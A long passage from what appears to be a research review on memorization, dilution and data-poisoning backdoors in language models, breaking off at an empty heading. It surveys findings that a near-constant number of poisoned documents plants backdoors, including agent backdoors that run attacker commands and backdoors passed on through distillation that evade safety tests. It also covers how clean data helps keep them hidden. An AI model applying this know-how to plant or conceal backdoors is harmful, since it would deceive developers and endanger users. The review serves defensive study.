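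An old contribution can also remain in the parameters but stop helping the model predict the text it came from. The optimizer calculates each update to improve predictions given the other parameters at that moment, and those parameters may later change too much for the update to still help. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) call this minimizer drift in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*.

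They studied it by taking finished models and measuring their loss on every batch of their own training data, in the original order. If surviving contributions determined what a model remembers, the loss would be lowest on the batches whose updates had the most weight in the final parameters. In a run where the learning rate rose and fell several times, the loss did dip at those batches. But the early dips were much shallower than the weights implied. To predict the curves, Bergsma and colleagues had to discount early batches:

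predicted loss = 1 − *c*(*t*)^*p* × *t*^*m*

The loss is scaled so that 1 means the batch has no advantage. *t* is the fraction of training completed when the model saw the batch, *c*(*t*) is the rescaled weight of the batch's update in the final parameters, and *p* and *m* are fitted constants. When *m* is large, early batches have little effect even if their contributions remain in the final parameters.

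Applying Bordt and colleagues' formula to Wei and colleagues' timing runs shows how much the bound can leave out. These runs had 48,000 updates and a weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. An update from the middle of the first quarter would keep about 44% of its original contribution. Its learning rate was also about seven times that of an update from the middle of the last quarter, so it would have roughly three times as much direct weight in the final parameters. If weight decay were the only cause of forgetting, the model should therefore have remembered the early texts better. It had forgotten them and remembered the late ones, so later gradients and drift must have caused most of the forgetting.

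Late texts don't always have the advantage, however. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters and cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The final model had its lowest loss on batches from just before the cut. Later batches had hardly changed the parameters. The best-remembered part of a run therefore depends on how quickly the learning rate falls as well as on how much training follows.

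These researchers also found that, across models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the differences in loss between batches shrank as the number of training tokens per parameter grew. They did not deliberately repeat any text in these runs, so dilution seems to affect text that a model sees once as well as text with many copies.

### Exact copies and small models

The contamination experiments measure how well models memorize exact copies, and small models seem to learn little else from those copies. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. In both cases, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models that had trained on hundreds of copies.

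The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model shows the same limit for multiple-choice questions. When Wei and colleagues trained it on paraphrases of test questions, it scored at chance on the originals. On another benchmark, the Hubble models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. The limit did not apply to facts in the paraphrased biographies.

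Larger models may transfer more between wordings. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gained more than 20 points from training on rephrased test questions. They avoided rephrased questions because their own models were probably too small to benefit as much. How far a larger corpus dilutes paraphrased material is still an open question. The Hubble models that trained on paraphrases all used 100 billion tokens, so they can't show the effect of a larger corpus.

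The findings also come from models of different sizes. Evidence that a larger corpus weakens memorization comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and evidence of substantial forgetting after the last copy comes from models with up to 7 billion. The separate effects of copies, parameters and tokens were measured in models with at most 1.6 billion parameters, and early and late insertion were compared in models with one billion. Complete forgetting of 144 copies was observed at only one model size, 124 million parameters, and did not recur at 1.5 billion.

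Bordt and colleagues also warn against applying their forgetting results to random strings and unique identifiers. Benchmark questions use common words and ideas that appear in much of the later training text, so training keeps changing how the model handles them. The model might forget faster or slower when a string appears nowhere else.

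## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Before 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues argued that the number of poisoned documents matters instead, and that a backdoor needs hardly more of them in a large corpus than in a small one. If they are right, training on more clean text gives a developer little protection against backdoors, even though it weakens memorization of passages and test questions.

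### What 0.1% of the data means

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. Their four attacks made a model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a particular product or false claim. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after post-training.

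Zhang and colleagues then cut the poison share for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It still clearly worked at 0.001%, but no longer did at 0.0001%.

They considered 0.1% achievable because of an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data. That would be almost 0.3% of the corpus. But if a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because the amount of poisoned text required grows with the training run. Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, or at least 14 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 14 billion. An attacker would have to place over 8 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

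Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the assumption, because each time they reduced the share of poisoned documents, they reduced the number by the same factor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) had already given a reason to doubt it, though in a different kind of model, one that learns to match related inputs such as pictures and captions. Attack success stayed almost constant as the researchers shrank a dataset of three million examples. The only significant change came with 75 poisoned examples among more than a million.

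### Three poison counts in 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

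The backdoor made a model write gibberish in response to a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out excerpts, and counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. They chose that threshold because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training.

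The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data. The table gives this share for the other model sizes, along with the average distance between poisoned documents and the amount of poison needed to reach a 0.1% share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Average distance between them | 0.1% of the corpus |
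|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | 12 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens | 40 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | 140 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens | 260 million tokens |

Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would take about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

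Zhang and colleagues' results agree with Souly and colleagues' when both are measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and worked with 420,000. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues used different documents and measured the effect after post-training.

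Three document counts are too few to show that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. The final results would look the same if the smallest model needed just over 100 documents and the largest, trained on a corpus 22 times larger, needed 250. In that case, the number needed would grow as roughly the 0.3 power of corpus size. A corpus a thousand times larger would then need about eight times as many poisoned documents.

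Measurements during training suggest that larger models don't need more poisoned documents, and may need slightly fewer. In plots published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model took 150 to 250. So the runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of the threshold.

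In most of these runs, the corpus grew with the model. A constant count is less surprising under those conditions, because Bordt and colleagues' benchmark questions with four copies also kept their effect when both grew. The runs with half and double the usual data are better evidence about dilution, because they changed only the corpus. When the 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. The number also stayed about the same for the 2-billion-parameter model when its corpus was halved or doubled.

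That is only a fourfold range, and it ends at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Bordt and colleagues' test questions also still had an effect at that ratio and lost it only with much more data. The pretraining runs therefore don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a model trained as long as OLMo-7B.

### Poisoned examples per update

To study how the arrangement of poisoned examples affects the attack, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. This time they planted the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Over 300 updates, they varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. At a low share, the model had processed far more clean text by the time it reached a given count, but this made little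 difference.

In other runs, poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches occurred at every update, every second update or every fifth. For a given number of poisoned examples, the frequency of poisoned batches had little effect. However, a model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so a thousand poisoned examples take about ten updates at 10% density but only two at 50%. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately. In a realistic attack, poisoned documents would rarely share a batch, so each would usually be in a separate update.

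They also tested whether long training on clean data protects a model. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 updates into training, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or 4,096 examples, although the last checkpoint had processed four times as much clean data as the first. The attack may have needed that many poisoned examples because they were packed into so few updates, which would fit the hypothesis.

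### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test a much wider range of clean data amounts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. This hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect on the attack success rate.

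The researchers fitted an equation to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the count rises by only three or four. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations would fit similarly well over this range, so the formula is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

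A repeat of the test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the backdoor that makes the model switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the training settings. With the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced it from 90 to 20. A figure such as 250 documents therefore applies only to particular training settings.

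The amount of clean data can also matter, depending on where the poisoned examples appear. When they all came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The researchers have no good explanation for this. It also differs from the Pythia result, where far more clean pretraining beforehand made no difference.

### Clean training after the poison

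A backdoor can fade once the poisoned examples stop. Souly and colleagues continued training three poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% in each model. The models had learned the backdoor from different arrangements of poisoned batches, and their success rates fell at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 updates. The researchers thought three cases were too few to say which arrangements produce lasting backdoors.

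They also trained the checkpoint from 142,000 updates on five poisoned batches, then on clean data for the rest of Pythia's original schedule. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean updates, the same pattern Chang and colleagues found for facts about invented subjects. Near-trigger accuracy recovered almost completely, so the backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

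Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more in Llama. After 100,000 clean examples, its success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

In a final test, the researchers trained poisoned models to do the opposite of what the backdoor had taught them, which meant answering German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Ordinary post-training is less targeted, because its designers don't know what the hidden behaviour is. Souly and colleagues did not put any of the 72 models through full post-training, so their results don't show how many documents a backdoor needs to survive it.

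### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example but their additional clean training data weakens the backdoor, the two effects could offset each other and keep the required number of poisoned documents constant. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers have to fix both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They used one dataset to train models to comply with harmful requests, another to train hostility towards a politician, and a third to train a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

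Larger models learned harmful compliance more strongly. For each unit of the logarithm of model size, the harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) rose by an additional 0.063 (standard error 0.020). If the logarithm is natural, the score of a model ten times as large would rise by about 0.15 more. The slope for political hostility was 0.040, which was also statistically significant. The slope for the code backdoor, the only conditional behaviour of the three, was 0.024 and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

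Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, could be responsible. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually vulnerable. The trend for the code backdoor became significant in most epochs when the researchers excluded Gemma 2, but they did so only after seeing its results.

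Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), after fine-tuning with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made over twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. According to Bowen and colleagues, the largest model in a second experiment from that study was less susceptible than the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models more readily repeated their private instructions, but saw no clear effect of size for their other attacks.

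*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences. It studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, and plants a backdoor that makes them run a command chosen by the attacker. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with a poison share of 0.1%. After full post-training, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the 600-million-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% in the 4-billion model. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In a single attempt, the largest model produced it 50.9% of the time. With a different trigger, the three success rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

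These results make it plausible that larger models' greater susceptibility offsets some of the dilution in the Chinchilla-optimal runs. Model size can't explain why the hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had so little effect, because the model stayed the same size throughout.

### Where the poison share still matters

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Its backdoor makes a 4-billion-parameter agent take a hidden harmful action alongside the one the user requested. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The paper counted the backdoor as installed if the agent took the hidden action on at least 90% of triggered requests.

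No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome, so the experiment is evidence that Souly and colleagues' rule also holds for a more complex behaviour, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the outcome. Four runs with identical data and almost identical final losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

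The balance between clean and poisoned data did affect how well the model confined the behaviour to the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Clean examples thus helped the model learn not to show the behaviour without the trigger, which makes a backdoor harder to notice.

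The poison share is also the usual measure in studies of general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poison share and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. A smooth theory of learning predicts an exponent of 2, so that halving the share would reduce the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Each comparison used about the same number of training tokens, so count and share rose together, and the results don't show which of the two determines general damage. The formula describes damage that grows gradually, whereas the gibberish backdoor appeared abruptly after a certain number of documents.

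### When 250 documents are not enough

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a developer can detect it without post-training. Hu and colleagues also tested small poison counts with their agents, training each model on a corpus roughly proportional to its size. The table shows success rates after full post-training for the less effective of their two triggers. Each figure comes from a single run, again with 32 attempts per prompt.

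| Poisoned documents | 600 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents also produced a success rate of zero at all three sizes, including the largest.

This is the closest thing to a failed replication of the 250-document result, but the behaviour was harder to learn than in the original, and Hu and colleagues reported these runs only after post-training. The 250 documents may have failed to plant the backdoor, or later training may have removed it. With 50,000 documents, the backdoor worked far better in the middle-sized model than in the other two, so success followed neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data.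 Success rates in this setting vary greatly between random seeds, so single runs can't settle whether the required number is constant.

Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter. Judging from the shares they report, each had about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents is the closer match in total tokens. In that run, the largest model executed the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Neither group varied document length while keeping the number of documents fixed, so it is unclear whether an attacker needs a certain number of documents or a certain amount of text.

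## Why might backdoors resist dilution when passages do not?

Wei and colleagues found that models memorized inserted texts less well when the corpus was larger, but Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to install a backdoor regardless of corpus size.

Four explanations might reconcile the two results, and more than one could be true. Larger models may make up for larger corpora, different poisoned documents may reinforce one another, clean text may never correct the backdoor, and the success measures may hide its gradual weakening.

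### Larger models and longer runs

Wei and colleagues compared two corpora at a fixed model size, but in half of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs the model grew along with the corpus. The larger models could have offset dilution by learning more from each exposure, as they did for the test questions that Bordt and colleagues inserted four times. These runs may therefore not conflict with Wei and colleagues' results. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but make it conditional on extra clean data weakening the attack at least slightly.

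Their runs at a fixed model size showed no such weakening between half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model was trained on about 0.7 and 3.7 times the optimal amount, so the ranges overlap, but only Hubble showed dilution.

The absolute length of the runs could still matter, and Chang and colleagues' forgetting law gives a rough way to check. Suppose a run of *T* tokens contains *N* evenly spaced exposures. Each adds the same gain, which fades at the rate *a* and reaches zero after *Z* tokens. Averaging over all the exposures gives the total gain left at the end:

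- *N* × *a* × (log10(*Z*/*T*) + 0.43) if the run is shorter than *Z*
- *N* × *a* × 0.43 × *Z*/*T* if the run is longer than *Z*

In a short run, the total depends mainly on the count and only weakly on the size of the corpus. In a long run, it is proportional to the share, *N*/*T*. The same forgetting process can therefore produce either rule.

For exact copies in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, *a* was 0.24 and *Z* was 40 billion tokens. With these values, lengthening a run from 100 to 500 billion tokens, as in Hubble, cuts the total to a fifth. Lengthening it from 6 to 24 billion, as for the smallest poisoned model, cuts it only to about half. If backdoors faded like facts, that model would still have needed almost twice as many poisoned documents in the longest run, but it didn't. The constants come from a different model and invented facts, so the mismatch is only a hint that backdoors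 fade more slowly than facts.

The fine-tuning results are a stronger hint. The Llama runs used 1,000 to 100,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 30 to 3,100 updates. With the constants for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the same calculation predicts that the longest run needs 2.5 times as many poisoned examples as the shortest. Souly and colleagues' fitted equation gives an increase of only about a tenth. Model size was constant across these runs, so the difference can't be due to larger models learning more from each exposure.

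### Many documents, one rule

An attacker's 250 documents expose the model to one rule 250 times, even if the documents all differ. The backdoor should therefore be compared with a passage that has about 250 copies, and dilution is much harder to see at that level. In Hubble, a loss test identified book passages with 256 copies almost perfectly, even with the smaller model and the larger corpus. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's longer run, four copies lost almost all of their effect on accuracy, while 144 copies kept a little under half.

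This removes much of the apparent conflict, but not all of it. Partial weakening can't be detected from a test score near its maximum, and losing half the effect of 144 copies still counts as dilution.

The comparison also assumes that exposures to different documents add up as effectively as exposures to identical ones. Hubble's results on paraphrased biographies show that this can happen, but its results on paraphrased test questions show that it doesn't always.

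Looser connections between texts helped memorization even less. Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, because other documents in the corpus probably discuss those books. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. They also inserted chats that paired each username with a particular persona. The models were close to chance at picking the persona from a username. When picking the username from a persona, with ten to choose from, their best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies. Exposures seem to add up reliably only when the documents repeat the same link between a cue and a response, as poisoned documents do.

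A shared rule also needs less storage than a passage. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, a model that had reached its capacity memorized a fixed total amount, so it memorized less of each text as the dataset grew. It also replaced details of individual texts with knowledge that applied to many. A rule that improves predictions in 250 documents may count as such knowledge, unlike the wording of one passage. Morris and colleagues didn't study backdoors, so this is an inference.

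### Backdoors as memorized parts of an input

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, explicitly link backdoors to repetition. They study whether a model has memorized an *element*, which can be a word, phrase, sentence structure or writing style that many texts share, whereas research on memorization usually considers whole texts. A classifier has memorized an element if adding it to inputs that lack it switches the prediction to one particular label with high probability. By this definition, a backdoor is a memorized element, and the poisoned examples are its duplicates.

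Their theorem concerns the error on new inputs that contain the trigger, meaning how often the model fails to give the attacker's label. It says that the upper bound on this error falls as the trigger's share of the training examples rises. However, the proof uses the count. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error on new inputs < error on poisoned training examples + √[(ln *d* + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*N*)]

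Here *N* is the number of poisoned examples and *d* is the number of different models that training could produce. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so it appears to derive the constant count of poisoned examples.

The theorem doesn't explain why backdoors resist dilution, because its formula takes the error on the poisoned training examples as given. Dilution would increase that error by preventing the model from learning those examples or making it forget them. The bound is also far too loose for a language model. With 250 poisoned examples and *δ* = 0.05, the square root drops below one half only if *d* is less than about 10^53, so that 176 bits are enough to specify the model, whereas real models need billions of bits. And since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, it can't establish the paper's further claim that successful backdoors require duplication.

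The accompanying experiment doesn't separate the count of poisoned examples from their share of the dataset either, because the two rose together. Wang and colleagues put between 1 and 625 poisoned examples into a sentiment dataset of 6,920. The attack success rate stayed below 50% up to 25 examples and then rose.

As part of their defence, the researchers tested common words in the sentiment dataset as possible triggers. Of its 15,104 distinct words, 368 appeared in more than 0.5% of the examples, and only the planted word reliably changed the model's predictions. In a dataset of offensive posts, three insults that nobody had planted also worked as triggers, because they almost always came with the label "offensive". Frequency alone therefore doesn't create a backdoor, since a trigger also has to appear consistently with the same response.

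### Does clean text correct the rule?

A common word appears with every label, so the training data keeps correcting any fixed response to it. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in clean text, no clean example directly contradicts the backdoor. Test questions use ordinary words and ideas, and later text keeps changing how the model responds to them. Eichin and colleagues' measurements make it plausible that a backdoor with a rare trigger would survive later training, since other training data barely disturbed the texts that models had memorized from few copies.

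When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, they always matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. They increased the clean data a hundredfold by adding harmless instructions, which have little to do with harmful requests. The result shows that largely unrelated data hardly dilutes a backdoor, but the effect of a hundredfold increase in refusals remains unknown.

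The GPT-3.5 experiment with the switch to German comes closer to a direct test, because all the clean examples were English questions with English answers. These examples repeatedly trained the model to answer in English, the opposite of the backdoor behaviour, but never with the trigger present. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold again made little difference.

One weakness is that the clean examples were much less varied than pretraining text, as Souly and colleagues point out. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting depends on new text, so a narrow set of questions and answers may cause less forgetting than a varied corpus would.

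Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if the text never contains the trigger, as happened in Pythia and Llama once the poisoned examples stopped. The trigger's absence from clean text may slow forgetting but doesn't prevent it. In Llama, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, which suggests that backdoors resist dilution partly because the model keeps seeing poisoned examples during training.

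### What a success rate can hide

Some of the difference between passages and backdoors may come from how researchers score them. Suppose that extra clean text lowers the log-odds of a learned response from 6 to 4. If the backdoor depends on a single decision, such as whether to start writing in German, its success rate falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. A 50-token passage needs 50 correct decisions. If each token's log-odds also fall from 6 to 4, the chance of reciting the whole passage drops from 88% to 40%.

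This can't explain all of the dilution in Hubble, because Wei and colleagues also saw dilution in the loss on inserted passages, which doesn't depend on the model reciting them. But it could hide some weakening of backdoors. With 250 gibberish documents, perplexity rose by more than four times the threshold for success, so that backdoor could weaken a lot and still count as successful.

The timing of the attacks is evidence against this being the main explanation. If a larger corpus weakened the backdoor, the model would need more poisoned documents to cross the threshold, but models of the same size crossed it after about the same number regardless of corpus size. The fine-tuning curves for different amounts of clean data also nearly coincided, even at partial success rates, where a ceiling can't hide the effect of the extra data.

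### A theory of trigger strength

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, propose a mathematical explanation. They study a classifier that separates two clouds of points. The attacker takes a share *π* of the points in one cloud, shifts each by a distance *α* in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The shift is the trigger, and *α* is its strength. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, whose output is

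*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (*β*/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*

The sign of *f* determines the label. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second depends on how far a point lies along the direction *u*, called the feature, and *β* controls how strong that dependence is.

If the features are fixed in advance, a randomly chosen *u* will almost certainly miss the trigger in a high-dimensional space, so only the linear term matters. Training on the poisoned points tilts *w* by an amount proportional to *πα*. A new point with the trigger lies a distance *α* along the tilted direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to *πα*². To keep the attack equally successful as *π* falls, the attacker must hold *πα*² constant, which requires a strength *α* proportional to *π*^(−1/2).

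If the network learns its features, *u* can line up with the trigger. Training then makes *β* proportional to *πα*². The neuron multiplies *β* by the square of the trigger's displacement, so the score changes by an amount proportional to *πα*⁴, and the required trigger strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/4). Cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times stronger with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones.

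Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the constant number of poisoned documents. But in their theory, the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share of the training data falls, though more slowly than the share shrinks. From Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the share made up by 250 poisoned documents fell about 22-fold. Under the theory, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times stronger with fixed features or 2.2 times stronger with learned ones. In the experiment, the kind of trigger stayed the same and the attack still worked.

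The theory's own formulas show what should happen when the trigger doesn't change. For small shares and learned features, the attack success rate is

Φ(−*S* + [(1 + 2*S*²)/*S*] × *q*/(4 + *q*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *S* measures how well separated the clouds are, and *q* is proportional to *πα*⁴. With *S* = 1.5, an attack that starts with a 90% success rate falls to about 55% when the share drops to a quarter of its starting value, and to 15% when it drops to one twenty-second. The drops are exactly the same with fixed features, because success then also depends on *π* multiplied by a constant. Learned features make a weak trigger more effective, but they don't make a given trigger more resistant to dilution.

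The theory can't predict a constant count of poisoned examples because it assumes unlimited data and a classifier that minimizes the average loss, so the poison affects the result only through its share of the data. The smooth theory that Halder and colleagues analyse for general damage also assumes unlimited data. In their separate model with finite data, the average number of poisoned examples per dimension matters, and the predicted damage follows a different power of the poison share. A theory of constant counts would probably also need finite data, along with an account of learning and forgetting over time.

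In the experiments with the quadratic neuron, the slopes matched the predictions for synthetic data and for data modelled on three sets of images. But these experiments used poison shares of 1% to 36%, thousands of times the share in the largest poisoned language model. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a trigger that an attacker can make continuously stronger.

Even where such a trigger exists, making it stronger doesn't always make the attack more successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) vary the trigger's strength in training but keep it fixed at test time. In their linear models, the attack success rate peaks and then declines as training strength increases, because the model classifies strongly marked examples easily and learns little from them. An image classifier with learned features showed the same peak.

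For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues' formula for how closely the classifier aligns with the trigger has the form *Aα*/(*B* + *Cα*²), where *α* is the trigger's strength in training. Its maximum over *α* is *A*/(2√(*BC*)). When the poison share is small, *A* and *C* are proportional to it and *B* doesn't depend on it, so the maximum alignment is proportional to the square root of the share. Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore cuts the maximum alignment tenfold. This is a further reason to doubt that a stronger trigger can fully compensate for dilution.

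### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published experiment inserts passages and conditional behaviours into the same corpora at equal exposure counts. A suitable experiment could use a harmless behaviour, such as switching to German after a rare phrase. Researchers would train billion-parameter models on 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens, with 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 exposures scattered through each corpus. The longest run would be as long as Hubble's.

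One group of models would train on identical copies of a passage, a second on identical copies of one document that shows the behaviour, and a third on different documents that all show it. A fourth group would train on the third group's documents plus ordinary English texts that contain the phrase, added at a constant rate per billion tokens. The researchers would record the log probability of the learned response and the success rate, and repeat part of the experiment with larger models.

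| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Larger models offset dilution | The behaviour weakens in larger corpora at a fixed model size, but not when the model grows too |
| Short runs leave little time to forget | The count determines the outcome in small corpora, and the share does in large ones |
| Different documents reinforce a shared rule | Different documents resist dilution better than the same number of identical copies |
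| Clean text never corrects the rule | The behaviour weakens much faster when ordinary texts contain the phrase |
| The success rate hides weakening | The log probability falls while the success rate stays high |

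## Do more epochs strengthen a backdoor?

Each extra epoch shows a model the same poisoned examples again. If the number of exposures determines whether a model learns a backdoor, an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples when the developer trains for more epochs. Nearly all the evidence comes from post-training, where developers often make several passes over a small dataset.

### Ten triggered prompts

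*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. Some developers use this method to teach a student to refuse harmful requests. The teachers in this experiment refused such requests, but complied with about 90% of them when a trigger was present. The students started without a backdoor and trained on 1,000 clean prompts and between 10 and 100 prompts that contained the trigger.

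With ten triggered prompts and a teacher and student of 3 billion parameters each, the attack success rate was 2.4% after eight epochs, 44.7% after 12 and about 67% after 16. In a pair with 7 billion parameters each, the rate rose mainly in the last two epochs and reached 27%. Both students still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor.

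The 7-billion-parameter student already complied with about 16% of harmful requests before distillation, with or without the trigger, so the net rise to 27% is small. The new effect is that the trigger now makes a difference. Distillation first taught the student to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, and then compliance returned only for triggered requests.

Ten triggered prompts had no visible effect when the teacher was larger than the student. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the backdoor's success rate was 0.4% after 16 epochs. With 30 triggered prompts, the same pair's success rate rose from 0.8% after eight epochs to 80.9% after 16, so a student smaller than its teacher can still learn the backdoor.

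*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for visual backdoors. The backdoor's success rate stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. The timing of the rise varied between random seeds, but success rates varied much less once the backdoor was established. A low success rate partway through one run is therefore weak evidence that the student will stay free of the backdoor.

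### Why the rise comes late

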